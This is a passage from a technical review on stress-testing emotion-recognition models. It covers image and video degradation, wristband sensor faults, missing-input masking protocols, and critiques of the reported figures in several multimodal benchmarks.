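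Applying a wider range of automatic edits to the training images helped, as did adding a smoothing filter inside the network before each reduction in resolution. A DenseNet with both changes had a lower error than ARM on the damaged photographs, although ARM was more than five points better on clean ones. The edits made every network more robust to corruption but made only SENet more stable.

These test sets degrade face images that have already been detected, cropped and aligned, so they don't test the detector. A network that always predicts "neutral" would also score well on flip rate, as it would on other stability measures.

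### Compressed video

In *Automatic Emotion Recognition from Videos*, Morjan and Cojocar (2025) converted one video of a person talking into 65 combinations of file format, resolution and bitrate. They ran two recent expression networks, POSTER++ and DAN, on every frame and counted how often the predicted emotion matched the prediction from the best version. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the video has no emotion labels.

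| Version | Faces found | POSTER++ agreement, found faces | POSTER++ agreement, all baseline faces | DAN agreement, found faces | DAN agreement, all baseline faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quality | 13,216 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ogg video, 720p, 128 kbps | 11,340 | 58% | 50% | 74% | 64% |
| 3GP, 360p, 128 kbps | 9,651 | 46% | 33% | 70% | 51% |

In the worst version, the detector lost 27% of the faces it had found in the baseline version. The true loss is larger, because the detector, an old method called a Haar cascade, had missed more than a fifth of the faces even at the best quality. The face was visible in all of the video's roughly 16,900 frames (9 minutes 24 seconds at 30 frames a second).

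Moderate compression did far less harm. With the common H.264 codec at 720p, POSTER++ matched its baseline on about 90% of detected frames at 500 kbps and 85% at 128 kbps. The paper also reports an advantage for the newer VP9 codec, but this is doubtful because, according to its methods section, those files used H.264. The test used only one speaker and one video, so the exact percentages won't apply to other recordings. A team can easily repeat the test with the codec and bitrates of its own video link.

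### Multimodal language models

General-purpose models that accept pictures and video don't need a separate face detector, so if they miss a face, the only sign is a poor answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 20 such models 11,072 face photographs in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 61.6% of them, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right on only about 23%. The researchers attribute most of the GPT models' errors to blurry photographs, which these models tended to label "neutral".

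Blur can't fully explain GPT-4o's score of 1.4% on happiness, because the other models received the same photographs and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 81.5%. GPT-4o must have failed on sharp, smiling faces as well. A controlled test would blur sharp photographs step by step and measure how much the share of "neutral" answers grows.

*Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,000 video clips divided into subsets with different kinds of damage. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the models. Guessing among the seven emotions would give about 14%.

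| Model | Intact | Facial details lost | Facial structure lost | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 48.1 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.1 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.8 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 49.5 |

GPT-5 nano scores twice as high on clips with no picture as on clips with one, but the subsets appear to contain different clips, so comparing the columns doesn't show how the damage affected any one clip. The clips without pictures may have more expressive voices, or the small GPT models may handle video badly. Jia and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models perform much worse when facial detail degrades, but Gemini's scores don't support this.

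*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests 23 open models with the same questions on a clean and a damaged version of each video. Glass obstructing the view lowered accuracy by 20.1 points on average, poor focus by 14.1, overexposure by 5.7 and transmission errors by 4.4. The questions are about video in general, so the drops may differ for emotion recognition, but an emotion test can use the same paired design.

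*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) removed background noise from the sound and picture of real recordings and found no systematic improvement. The correlation between Gemini 3 Flash's ratings and the reference scores rose from 0.45 to 0.47 without examples in the prompt and fell from 0.49 to 0.45 with three. Both changes are well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.08. If cleaning the recordings doesn't help, noise may not be the main problem, and the team should look for other causes, such as expressions that are subtler than those of actors.

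### What goes wrong at the wrist

A skin-conductance sensor applies a small voltage across two electrodes and measures the current. Sweat conducts electricity, so the conductance, measured in microsiemens (µS), rises when the sweat glands become active. *Beyond EDA* (Sosa, Fontecchio and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 papers on wearable stress detection, describes the signal as a baseline that drifts over tens of seconds to minutes, plus responses that rise and fade within a few seconds. An optical pulse sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the reading dips slightly with each heartbeat.

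| Fault | Skin conductance | Optical pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The electrodes slide or press harder, and the reading jumps | The light path changes, often by more than a heartbeat changes it |
| Loose contact | The reading drops as the electrodes lift, then jumps back | Room light leaks in and the pulse gets weaker |
| Heat | Sweating to cool the body raises the baseline | Blood vessels widen and the pulse gets larger |
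| Saturation | The reading sticks at its maximum and responses disappear | Strong light pins the sensor at its limit and beats disappear |

Heat differs from the other three because the sensor is working correctly. The sweat it measures is real but caused by heat rather than emotion, so no filter can remove it. The same is true of sweat from exercise.

Rhythmic movement is also hard to filter out. An arm that swings 100 times a minute adds a wave at 1.67 cycles a second, the same frequency as a pulse of 100 beats a minute. A filter that keeps every plausible heart rate keeps this wave too, but an accelerometer can detect the swing. *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables* (Bolpagni, Pardini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 papers on personalised models, 11 of which used motion data both to clean the signals and to tell mental stress from physical activity.

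Movements as small as typing also disturbed wrist signals in an experiment cited by Sosa and colleagues. People did various computer tasks while wearing several sensors, and neither skin conductance nor wrist heart rate consistently distinguished the tasks.

### Synthetic faults and recorded movement

The simplest wristband test inserts spikes, flat stretches and gaps into a clean recording. The tester controls their size and position, and so can produce exactly the app's planned contact losses of 10%, 30% and 60% of each window. But real faults have more complicated shapes and affect several signals at once. If the test adds strong noise to the pulse while the accelerometer shows a resting arm, a model that uses movement to judge signal quality receives a combination that doesn't occur in real life.

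Recorded movement is more realistic but harder to add. A pulse recording from someone walking contains that person's own heartbeat, so adding it to another recording produces two pulses. The team can avoid mixing recordings by putting a wristband on each arm of the same person. The person rests one arm and types or gestures with the other, or wears the other strap loosely. The two arms never match exactly, so the team should first record both at rest and subtract the difference between them.

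A model can pass either kind of test for the wrong reason. In an experiment that Sosa and colleagues describe, classification accuracy on WESAD was 96% with accelerometer data alone and 92% with skin conductance alone. People move differently while giving a speech than while sitting quietly. A model with access to the accelerometer could therefore score well on WESAD even with a ruined pulse signal, but this shortcut wouldn't work for someone stressed at a desk. The tester should run the damage test with and without the accelerometer.

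Published robustness results often omit how much accuracy a model loses to noise, which a tester needs to know. *Generalized multisensor wearable signal fusion for emotion recognition* tested a model called GM-FuseNet on WESAD and on CASE, another public set of body signals. It reports an improvement of 2% to 4% in accuracy and F1 across test conditions that include noisy and missing signals. This gain shows that GM-FuseNet did better than other designs, but not how far its own accuracy fell when noise was added.

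### Repairs that look like stress

Cleaning a signal can make an obvious fault look like a real response. Suppose a bump adds 1 µS to one skin-conductance sample, at four samples a second. Sweat glands don't react within a quarter of a second, so a simple check on how fast the signal rises would reject the spike. But if the software first averages the signal over two seconds, it spreads the spike over eight samples, each 0.125 µS too high. The spike now lasts about as long as a real response, and a peak counter with a threshold of 0.05 µS will count it. The software should therefore remove impossible values before smoothing the signal.

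Interpolation, which fills a gap with estimated values, causes a similar error. If skin conductance is 2.0 µS when contact fails and 2.4 µS when it returns five seconds later, a straight line between the two values looks like a steady rise in arousal. The second value may be higher only because the strap now sits more tightly.

Heartbeats are affected too. A common measure of their variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals. It tends to fall under stress. Suppose the true RMSSD over a minute is 40 milliseconds, and the software loses 20 seconds of beats and fills them with equal intervals. The differences in the filled part are zero, so the new value is about

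40 × √(40/60) = 33 milliseconds

The wearer's heart hasn't changed, but its variability appears to have fallen by 18%, or by 29% with 30 seconds missing. Movement can cause the opposite error by adding a false beat, such as one that splits an interval of 800 milliseconds into 300 and 500. Even if the true heartbeat were perfectly regular, that one beat would raise the RMSSD over a minute from zero to about 71 milliseconds and could hide real stress.

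Software that combines skin conductance with the much faster pulse signal often resamples both onto one time grid, which Sosa and colleagues warn can distort the signals. A tester can check whether resampling or other signal repairs cause false responses by inserting gaps into calm recordings, running the full cleaning process and counting how many windows change from "not stressed" to "stressed".

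### What discarding bad windows costs

The alternative to repairing a bad window is to discard it. Coverage is the share of windows that still get a prediction. In an invented example, a wristband records 1,000 windows, 100 of them stressful. Movement spoils 300 windows, including 60 of the stressful ones, because people tend to move when under pressure.

| | Keep all windows | Discard the 300 bad ones |
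|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Correct predictions | 873 of 1,000 (87%) | 657 of 700 (94%) |
| Stressful windows detected | 54 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| False alarms | 81 | 33 |

The filter raises accuracy by seven points and removes more than half of the false alarms, but the system now detects only 30 of the 100 stressful windows. If the tester calculates recall only on the windows that remain, it is 30 out of 40, or 75%, so the filter seems to have improved recall too. The filter may still be worth having in the stress app, where needless offers matter more than missed ones, but a system that alerts a nurse might be better without it.

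The team should therefore report coverage separately for stressed and unstressed windows, and for each person, since a loose strap can stop the app from giving results for one wearer all day. They should set the quality threshold, like the cut-off for stress, on people outside the test group, because a strict enough threshold can make almost any model look accurate. Published papers often don't give enough detail to check this. Sosa and colleagues found that studies reported artefact handling and signal-quality filtering inconsistently, so an accuracy figure from a wearable study may apply to only part of the time people wore the device.

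## Testing with missing inputs

An emotion model loses one of its inputs when a user covers the laptop camera or a filter discards a bad window of wristband data. Testers simulate this with a mask, a table of ones and zeros that marks which inputs each test clip keeps. Much of the difference between benchmarks' results comes from differences in how they build their masks.

### Four ways to remove inputs

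Suppose a model uses text, audio and video. In fixed removal, the tester removes the same one or two inputs from every clip. Counting the test with all three inputs, this gives seven conditions, and comparing the model's results across them shows what each input contributes.

Random removal at a missing rate spreads the loss over the whole test set. If clip i loses kᵢ modalities,

missing rate = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / 3N

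Each clip has to keep at least one input, so the rate can't exceed two thirds.

The third protocol sets a probability, q, for each item. Each modality of a clip disappears with probability q, and the tester redraws any clip that loses all three. The chance that a clip loses k modalities is then

p(k) = C(3, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(3 − k) / (1 − q³), for k = 0, 1 or 2

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the three. With q at 0.5, one clip in seven stays complete, three in seven lose one input and three in seven lose two. The redrawing keeps the true missing rate below q. It works out at q(1 + q) / (1 + q + q²), which is 43% for a q of 0.5 and 54% for a q of 0.7. A result "at 0.7" therefore means little until the reader knows whether 0.7 is a rate or a probability.

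Words or frames can also go missing inside a stream that is otherwise present. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (Zhong, Huan and colleagues, 2025) defines several masks for this. One draws the lost positions at random from all three streams pooled, and another draws them separately for each stream. A third removes the same scattered moments from every stream, and a fourth removes one unbroken stretch, as a frozen video call would. The paper presents the pooled mask as general enough to include the loss of a whole modality, but in practice the mask almost never produces one. At a missing rate of 30%, the chance of losing every word of a 20-word sentence is about 0.3²⁰, or less than one in ten billion, so whole-modality loss needs its own test.

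### What the model receives instead

Most fusion networks require a value for every input, so the tester has to fill in the missing ones. Zeros are the usual choice, but they aren't always neutral. Suppose a wristband model standardises heart rate by subtracting 70 and dividing by 10. A zero inserted before this step becomes −7, which is outside the range for living wearers. A zero inserted after it represents exactly 70 beats a minute, which indicates a calm wearer. If the features measure the strength of facial movements, all zeros represent a motionless face, which a classifier may label neutral.

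Random noise, another filler, can stay within a plausible range, but it supplies false evidence instead of none. A missing flag is an extra input that marks the empty slots, so the model doesn't have to treat filler as real data. *MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses zeros and also passes the mask to the model. With multimodal language models, the tester can leave the video or audio out of the prompt.

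When testing a product, the missing input should be replaced with whatever the product sends to the model when a sensor fails. This filler may be a black frame, an empty transcript or the last good frame repeated. The repeated frame should be tested as a separate condition, because a frozen smile will keep producing "happy" until the fault ends. Running the same clips with two or three fillers takes little extra work, and if the scores differ a lot, the model is responding to the filler.

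### Masks that the model has already seen

In many papers, the same kinds of input are missing at the same rates in training and testing. The model can then learn how often each input is present. For example, if text is missing from 80% of clips in both training and testing, the model learns to depend on sound. Its test score doesn't predict how well it would work in a product where text is nearly always present and the camera is what fails.

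Lin and colleagues set two rules for MissMAC-Bench. Training may not assume anything about what will be missing, and each model must use one set of weights for every condition. They allow exceptions, because two of their methods can't train without masks and others use random masking to make training more robust. Pham and colleagues instead draw the training masks from the same distribution as the test masks, so their scores are for models trained on the same pattern of missing inputs they face in testing.

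Some methods train a separate model for every missing rate. Their accuracy curve over ten rates therefore combines results from ten models, while a product ships with one. Zhong and colleagues train their method, CIDer, once, at random missing rates between 0% and 100%. This is closer to real use, though the model is still trained on the same type of mask it is tested on.

The type of masking used in training also affects scores on intact clips. The MPLMM method sorted complete CMU-MOSI clips into positive and negative with 79.0% accuracy when whole modalities were removed in training, 75.9% with pooled feature loss, and 66.8% with separate feature loss. A tester who receives a finished model should ask which masks its developers used, include at least one other kind in the test, and report the score on complete inputs.

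### Twenty-seven methods with one set of weights each

Lin and colleagues compared 27 methods on CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI, IEMOCAP and MELD and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Some methods generate a substitute for the missing input. Others train the model to represent an incomplete clip the same way as the complete one, or adapt a small part of an existing network.

Text contributed most to accuracy in all the models tested. On CMU-MOSI, where the task is to sort clips of film reviews into seven levels of sentiment, the fusion method BBFN was right on 45.9% of clips with all inputs, 44.2% with text alone and 16.0% with sound and picture alone. On the acted dialogues of IEMOCAP, it scored 60.2%, 51.2% and 32.6% in the same three conditions. Adding sound and picture to text therefore raised accuracy by nine percentage points on IEMOCAP but by less than two on CMU-MOSI.

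Without text, several models score about the same as a model that gives every clip the same label. BBFN and three other methods have an F1 of 42.3 on CMU-MOSI when given only sound and video. A model that gives every clip the more common label, positive or negative, gets almost exactly this score. About 58% of the clips have that label, so that class's F1 is 2 × 0.58 / 1.58 = 0.73, and weighting by the class's share gives 0.42. MissModal has an F1 of 25.1, which matches giving every clip the less common label.

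The benchmark favours text in two ways. Its sound and picture features come from ImageBind, a general-purpose network that wasn't built for emotion, and the sentiment scores on two of the four datasets measure valence, which listeners can often judge from wording. Mitra and colleagues found the reverse for arousal, which speech features predicted far better than a transcript did. We can safely conclude that text matters most for sentiment in film reviews, but a stress detector may depend mostly on another input.

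A larger language model can widen the gap between results with complete and missing inputs. Lin and colleagues replaced BERT (110 million parameters) with DeBERTaV3-large (434 million). On CMU-MOSI, the F1 of the ALMT method rose from 84.8 to 89.3 with complete inputs but fell from 61.9 to 55.7 at the highest missing rate. Its seven-level accuracy rose by more with text than without, so the gap between the two grew from 32.7 to 34.2 points. On IEMOCAP, however, the gap for the same method shrank from 23 points to 17. A team that upgrades its language model needs to repeat the missing-input tests, because scores with complete inputs can improve while scores with missing inputs get worse.

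### What a score at the highest missing rate measures

At a missing rate of two thirds, which Lin and colleagues round to 0.7, every clip has exactly one input left. Let cᵢ(m) be 1 if the model is right about clip i when it has only modality m, and 0 if it is wrong. If each modality is equally likely to survive, the chance of a right answer on that clip is [cᵢ(text) + cᵢ(sound) + cᵢ(picture)] / 3. Averaging over all the clips gives

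accuracy = (accuracy on text alone + accuracy on sound alone + accuracy on picture alone) / 3

The random test therefore adds nothing to the three fixed ones, apart from chance variation in the masks.

The benchmark's tables allow a rough check. They report only a joint score for sound and picture, so the check uses that score for each. The table shows seven-level accuracy on CMU-MOSI, in percent.

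| Method | Text alone | Sound and picture | Predicted, a third keep text | Reported at rate 0.7 | Predicted, half keep text | Reported at probability 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBFN | 44.2 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 |
| ALMT | 48.3 | 15.6 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| ITHP | 43.8 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| EUAR | 46.2 | 15.5 | 25.7 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 31.6 |
| FuseMoE | 43.2 | 19.0 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.4 |

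At the 0.7 rate, the prediction is within one point of the reported score for 17 of the 26 methods tested on CMU-MOSI, and within three points for all of them. It works less well when sound and picture together are much better than either alone. For LNLN on IEMOCAP, the predicted accuracy is 55.3%, but the reported accuracy is 46.9%. The prediction also fails for F1, which isn't an average over clips. For BBFN, the predicted F1 is 56.4, but the reported score is 61.3.

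The last two columns bear on one of the benchmark's main findings, that removal by item is consistently milder than removal over the whole dataset. Lin and colleagues recommend removal by item as more realistic, but they compare the hardest setting of each protocol, and these settings don't remove the same amount. For removal by item, the hardest setting is a probability of 1.0, where the formula for p(k) divides zero by zero. They describe it as a setting in which every clip lacks at least one input. The reported scores fit a test in which half the clips keep their text, as would happen if the six incomplete combinations were equally likely, since three of them include text. For removal over the whole dataset, the hardest setting is a rate of 0.7, at which only a third of the clips keep their text. The extra text is enough to explain the difference, so the finding is weak evidence of how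 the two protocols compare when they remove equal amounts.

This also limits what the headline scores can show about the methods. At the 0.7 rate, 17 of the 26 methods score between 24% and 27%. Raising the share of clips with text from a third to a half adds about five points to BBFN's score, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of those 17 scores.

Zhong and colleagues report every combination separately, and the pattern is even clearer. Their figures, in percent, are for classifying sentiment as positive or negative on CMU-MOSI.

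| Method | Text | Text and sound | Text and picture | Sound | Picture | Sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDer | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| LNLN | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| EMT-DLFR | 85.4 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| DMD | 84.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 42.2 | 54.3 | 42.2 |

CIDer's accuracy is about 86% with text and 57.8% without it, the same score as always giving the more common label. On sound alone, DMD scores 42.2%, the same as always giving the rarer label. The 15.6-point difference between them on sound alone therefore doesn't reflect a difference in how well they recognise emotion from a voice.

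A team can avoid random masks altogether by running the seven fixed conditions and weighting the results:

expected accuracy = sum over combinations of (share of clips with that combination × accuracy with it)

The shares can come from pilot logs, and changing them later requires no new runs. The same method works for recall and UAR. For F1, AUROC or CCC, the team has to pool the weighted predictions before computing the score. The formula assumes that whether an input is missing is unrelated to the clip's content.

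### Competence and resilience

Lin and colleagues use two summary figures to compare methods over a range of missing rates. Competence is the mean score over all the conditions in a protocol. Resilience is the standard deviation of those scores, so lower is better. They find that methods that generate the missing input or adapt part of the network tend to have both a high mean and a low standard deviation.

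The averaging result shows what these figures contain. If T is a model's score with text, O is its score without text and t is the share of clips that keep text, the score in each condition is roughly

t × T + (1 − t) × O

The standard deviation over conditions is then the standard deviation of t, which is the same for every model, multiplied by the gap between T and O. A model can narrow the gap by getting better without text or by getting worse with it. CPM-Net's gap on CMU-MOSI is small because it scores poorly even with text. It scored 16.4% with all inputs, 17.2% with text and 16.8% without text, while giving every clip the same answer scores about 15.5%. Lin and colleagues correctly describe it as relatively balanced, but its scores are too low for any product to use it. Resilience is informative only among models with acceptable scores on complete inputs.

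### Unequal missing rates

The formulas so far assume that every modality is equally likely to be missing. In practice, a camera may be off half the time while the microphone almost never fails. Pham and colleagues test such imbalances by giving each modality its own missing probability, then comparing the results with a setting in which all modalities share the average of those probabilities. They use the datasets CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI, IEMOCAP and the Chinese corpus CH-SIMS.

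The table shows how accurately two methods classify sentiment in CMU-MOSI as positive or negative. RedCore was designed for modalities that go missing at different rates, and Ada2I balances how fast the model learns from each modality. The shares of clips that keep text are calculated from the probabilities of losing each modality, after redrawing the clips that lose all of them.

| Equal probability | Unequal: sound, picture, text | Clips that keep text | RedCore | Ada2I |
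|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 72% → 40% | 68.8 → 62.9 | 70.4 → 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 57% → 22% | 65.2 → 59.5 | 63.9 → 55.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 46% → 14% | 61.4 → 54.6 | 54.5 → 52.1 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that imbalance harms every family of methods. But text has the highest missing probability in all three unequal settings, a choice they call illustrative, so most of the drop could come from losing text rather than imbalance itself. The average missing rates in the equal and unequal settings also don't exactly match, because redrawing changes them. In the last row, the equal setting removes 54% of the slots and the unequal one 58%.

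Their experiments with pairs of modalities help to separate the two explanations. On IEMOCAP with only sound and text, they varied the probability that each input was missing. When it changed from 0.3 for both to 0.4 for sound and 0.2 for text, the accuracy of the GCNet method rose from 70.1% to 73.8%. When it changed from 0.5 for both to 0.3 for sound and 0.7 for text, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 66.5%. Results vary by as much as eight points between runs, so neither change is certain, but both are in the direction expected if losing text lowers accuracy. A team that wants to measure the effect of imbalance itself should give each modality the highest missing rate in turn.

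The benchmark also offers two diagnostic indices. The Modality Equity Index is meant to measure how evenly the modalities contribute, with 1 for perfect balance. But the printed formula subtracts a measure of spread from the logarithm of the number of modalities, and these are equal when the modalities contribute equally, so perfect balance gives 0. Anyone who uses the index should check in the code whether a higher value means more balance. The Modality Learning Index compares how the training updates from each modality fluctuate, so it is useful to a developer but not to a tester who has only the finished model.

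### Missing words and frames on shifted data

CIDer, a method by Zhong and colleagues, addresses both missing features and shifted data. For missing features, it runs one network on the complete clip and on a masked copy, and trains the masked run to match the complete one in its features, attention and final representation. For shifted data, it makes a second prediction from a reduced text that keeps only frequent words whose use differs between labels, such as a word that happens to occur mostly in negative clips. It then subtracts part of that prediction from the main one to reduce the influence of these associations between words and labels.

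One test combines missing features with a shift between training and test data. It uses a version of CMU-MOSI rearranged so that the mix of words, and with it the mix of labels, differs between the two sets. Results are the percentage of examples correctly classified as positive or negative in sentiment. For feature loss, the score is the area under the accuracy curve as the missing rate goes from 0 to 100%.

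| Method | Complete | Feature loss | Shifted words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDer | 86.4 | 72.1 | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| LNLN | 85.2 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 62.4 |
| EMT-DLFR | 83.4 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 62.3 |
| DMD | 84.2 | 63.7 | 74.0 | 60.3 |

CIDer does best in every column with about 248,000 parameters beyond its BERT text encoder, compared with 6.5 million for LNLN. Its combined loss is 20.6 points, slightly less than the 22.6-point sum of the two separate losses. On the larger CMU-MOSEI, the combined loss is 20.9 points and the sum is only 16.3, so a team can't estimate the joint effect from separate tests. CIDer also transfers fairly well between the two corpora. When trained on CMU-MOSEI and tested on CMU-MOSI, it scores 84.4% with complete inputs and 69.6% with feature loss.

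One weakness of the area under the curve is that it includes a missing rate of 100%, where the model has no input. If CIDer's accuracy fell in a straight line from 86.4% to 57.8%, the accuracy of always giving the more common label, the area would be 72.1, exactly the reported figure. For DMD, a straight line from 84.2% to 42.2%, the accuracy of always giving the less common label, gives 63.2, close to the reported 63.7. Much of the eight-point difference between these methods may therefore come from which label each gives without input. Ending the curve at the highest missing rate in the product's logs would remove most of this effect.

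### Multimodal language models with parts missing

Jia and colleagues' benchmark, MIME, has conditions that remove facial detail, facial structure or the whole picture. It also has three conditions without sound, two of which degrade the face as well. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, has an F1 of only 46.6 over all conditions.

Jia and colleagues conclude that sound compensates for a degraded face. When facial detail is missing, the weighted F1 of Qwen3.5-27B is 46.8 with sound and 30.8 without, and Gemini's is 49.8 with sound and 37.3 without. The results for missing facial structure don't support this conclusion, since Qwen3.5-27B scores 40.8 with sound and 44.4 without, and GPT-5 mini scores 34.7 with sound and 42.4 without. It would be odd for sound to help with a blurred face and hurt with a hidden one. A more likely explanation is that the conditions use different clips, as the results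 for missing pictures already suggested. Masking the same clips in all seven ways would show whether this explanation is right.

They also ask each model to describe the face, body, scene and sound before it names an emotion, and Qwen3.5-Plus rates each description from 0 to 10. Qwen3.5-Plus's own descriptions score 6.7 for noticing cues but 5.3 for inferring emotion from them, and the other models show the same gap. The ratings agree closely with those of three experts on 173 samples, but Qwen3.5-Plus gives itself the highest marks for both. Their overall index gives a 30% weight to whether the final label is correct, so part of its correlation with accuracy comes from that weighting.

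An input can also be present but misleading, such as cheerful words from someone with red eyes. *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both conflicting and missing inputs because both require the model to select which input to rely on. It uses 2,000 clips each from CMU-MOSI and CH-SIMS v2.0, a Chinese corpus that already has a separate label for each modality. For CMU-MOSI, five annotators labelled the text alone, then the sound alone, then the picture alone. In some clips all three labels match the overall label, and in others at least one contradicts it. Masking inputs produces the incomplete clips.

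To measure what each input adds, they use a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages the gain from adding a modality over every order in which the three could arrive. For the picture, with A for accuracy, this is

⅓ × [A(picture) − A(nothing)] + ⅙ × [A(text, picture) − A(text)] + ⅙ × [A(sound, picture) − A(sound)] + ⅓ × [A(all) − A(text, sound)]

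Suppose accuracy is 0.30 with no input, 0.60 with text, 0.50 with sound and 0.40 with the picture. Text and sound together give 0.66, text and picture 0.62, sound and picture 0.52, and all three 0.67. Averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added, the picture contributes 0.043 of the total gain of 0.37, or 12%. The calculation needs only the accuracies under the seven fixed conditions and a baseline for no input, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

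The picture's share of the total contribution was 33.3% when the modalities agreed and 20.8% when they conflicted. Accuracy on the picture alone was 16.0 points lower on conflicting clips than on agreeing ones, compared with drops of 10.4 points for text and 9.8 for sound. Sun and colleagues call this a collapse and attribute it partly to the large number of picture tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides its input. Many of these tokens show only background. Masking everything except the person made the picture help the final answer rather than harm it.

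Some of the fall may be appropriate, though. The overall label agrees most with the text label, and the text and picture labels agree least with each other. In the conflicting clips, the picture may often be the misleading input, and a good model should then rely on it less. Clips in which exactly one input disagrees with the overall label give better evidence of bias. Models were right least often when the picture was among the inputs that agreed with the overall label, and most often when text was.

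CHASE adds a small module that estimates whether a model's inputs conflict and shifts attention towards the more trustworthy ones, without retraining the model. The reported accuracy gains are 5.16% on conflicting clips and 6.03% on incomplete ones. If accuracy rises when a tester removes an input, that input is misleading the model, and averaging results over random masks will hide the problem.

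### Loss that comes in bursts and affects several sensors

Most benchmark masks spread the missing data evenly over time, but a loose strap or a dropped connection usually interrupts the recording for a while. A wristband with a 10% missing rate over an hour could lose six seconds of every minute, which leaves every 60-second window mostly intact, or six minutes in a row, which leaves several windows empty.

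A simple generator produces bursts of missing data with a chosen mean length. Each second, a working sensor fails with probability a and a failed one recovers with probability b. The mean burst lasts 1/b seconds, and the long-run missing rate is a / (a + b). For a 10% missing rate and a mean burst of 30 seconds, b is 1/30 and a is 1/270. The team can take the missing rate and mean burst length from pilot logs.

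On short clips, losing data in bursts may make little difference compared with scattered loss. Zhong and colleagues removed the same moments from all three streams and found that CIDer's summary accuracy on CMU-MOSI was 72.0% with scattered loss and 72.3% with one unbroken stretch missing. LNLN's fell from 70.2% to 69.0%, and EMT-DLFR's rose from 70.8% to 71.3%. One reason may be that a burst leaves the remaining words next to each other, so a language model can still use their context. This wouldn't help with a wristband recording, so the burst test is still worth running.

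One fault can also remove several inputs. Benchmarks treat text and sound as separate inputs, but in a video call the transcript comes from the microphone. If each input is independently missing 20% of the time, both are missing from 4% of clips. If the microphone fails 20% of the time, both are missing from 20% of clips, and the model has only the picture. A speech recogniser that doesn't support the speaker's language removes the text but leaves the sound, while switching off the camera leaves both. Based on CIDer's figures, losing the camera would not lower the score, but either of the other faults would lower it by 28.6 points. The team should therefore list the faults first and derive the masks from them.

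A single fault, such as a flat phone battery, can remove every input. The benchmarks exclude this case because a model can't recognise an emotion without any input, but it will occur when a product is in use. The tester should at least check that the system doesn't output an emotion in this case. The policy test covers what the system should do instead.

### Loss that depends on the emotion

People turn away from the camera when they cry, or switch it off, so video is missing more often in the clips that matter most. Statisticians call this "missing not at random". Masking inputs at random can't reproduce this pattern, even if the masking rate matches the rate of missing inputs in the logs.

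Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips show distress, and the camera loses the face in 15% of all clips. The model recognises 80% of distressed clips when the face is visible and 40% when it isn't. In the table, the share of clips with a missing face stays at 15%, and only who is affected changes.

| Loss in distress compared with calm | Faces lost, distressed clips | Faces lost, calm clips | Recall for distress |
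|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15% | 15% | 0.74 |
| 3 times as common | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.65 |
| 6 times as common | 60% | 10% | 0.56 |

A test that removes the face at random, at the correct missing rate, would give a recall of 0.74 for a system that may achieve only 0.56. The calculation uses only recall with and without the face and needs no new model runs, so a team can produce this table even when it has to guess the ratio. If the product passes only in the first row, the team needs to measure the ratio before release.

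Recall is hard to measure when people turn away, because the camera can't show how they looked afterwards. Self-reports can supply the label, but someone in distress may skip the questionnaire too. Existing corpora help little. Lian and colleagues, for example, kept only clips in which most frames showed a face. Masking those clips shows how well a model performs without the picture, but only for speakers who were facing the camera. Someone who has turned away may also be quieter or further from the microphone, so the true recall without the face could be lower than 40%.

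A missing face can also be evidence of distress. In the last row of the table, 60 of the 150 clips without a face (40%) show distress, compared with 10% of all clips. A model with a flag for missing inputs can learn this pattern from its training data and improve its score, but it will then report distress in a calm user who has put tape over the camera. To detect this error, the tester removes the face from clips of calm people and counts how many predictions change to distress.

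## Testing on new people, devices and settings

Most noise and missing-input tests alter recordings from the same corpus that supplied the training data. A product will also be used by new people, on other devices and in unstaged situations. Testers simulate these changes by choosing which recordings to keep out of training, and that choice alone can move a score from chance level to nearly perfect.

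### Four ways to split the data

| Test recordings | What differs from training | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Only the moment, and sometimes not even that | Almost nothing about new users |
| New people | The wearer or speaker | The model works for strangers under the same protocol |
| New corpus | People, task, labelling and often the device | The model has learned something that survives a change of protocol |
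| New setting | All of these, plus the disorder of ordinary life | The model may work in the product |

In leave-one-subject-out testing, the tester trains the model on data from everyone in a corpus except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does the same with whole corpora. If a stress detector scores 0.90 on new people from the same corpus and 0.60 on another corpus, unfamiliar wearers can't be the main cause of the drop. The lower score doesn't identify the main cause, because a new corpus changes many things at once.

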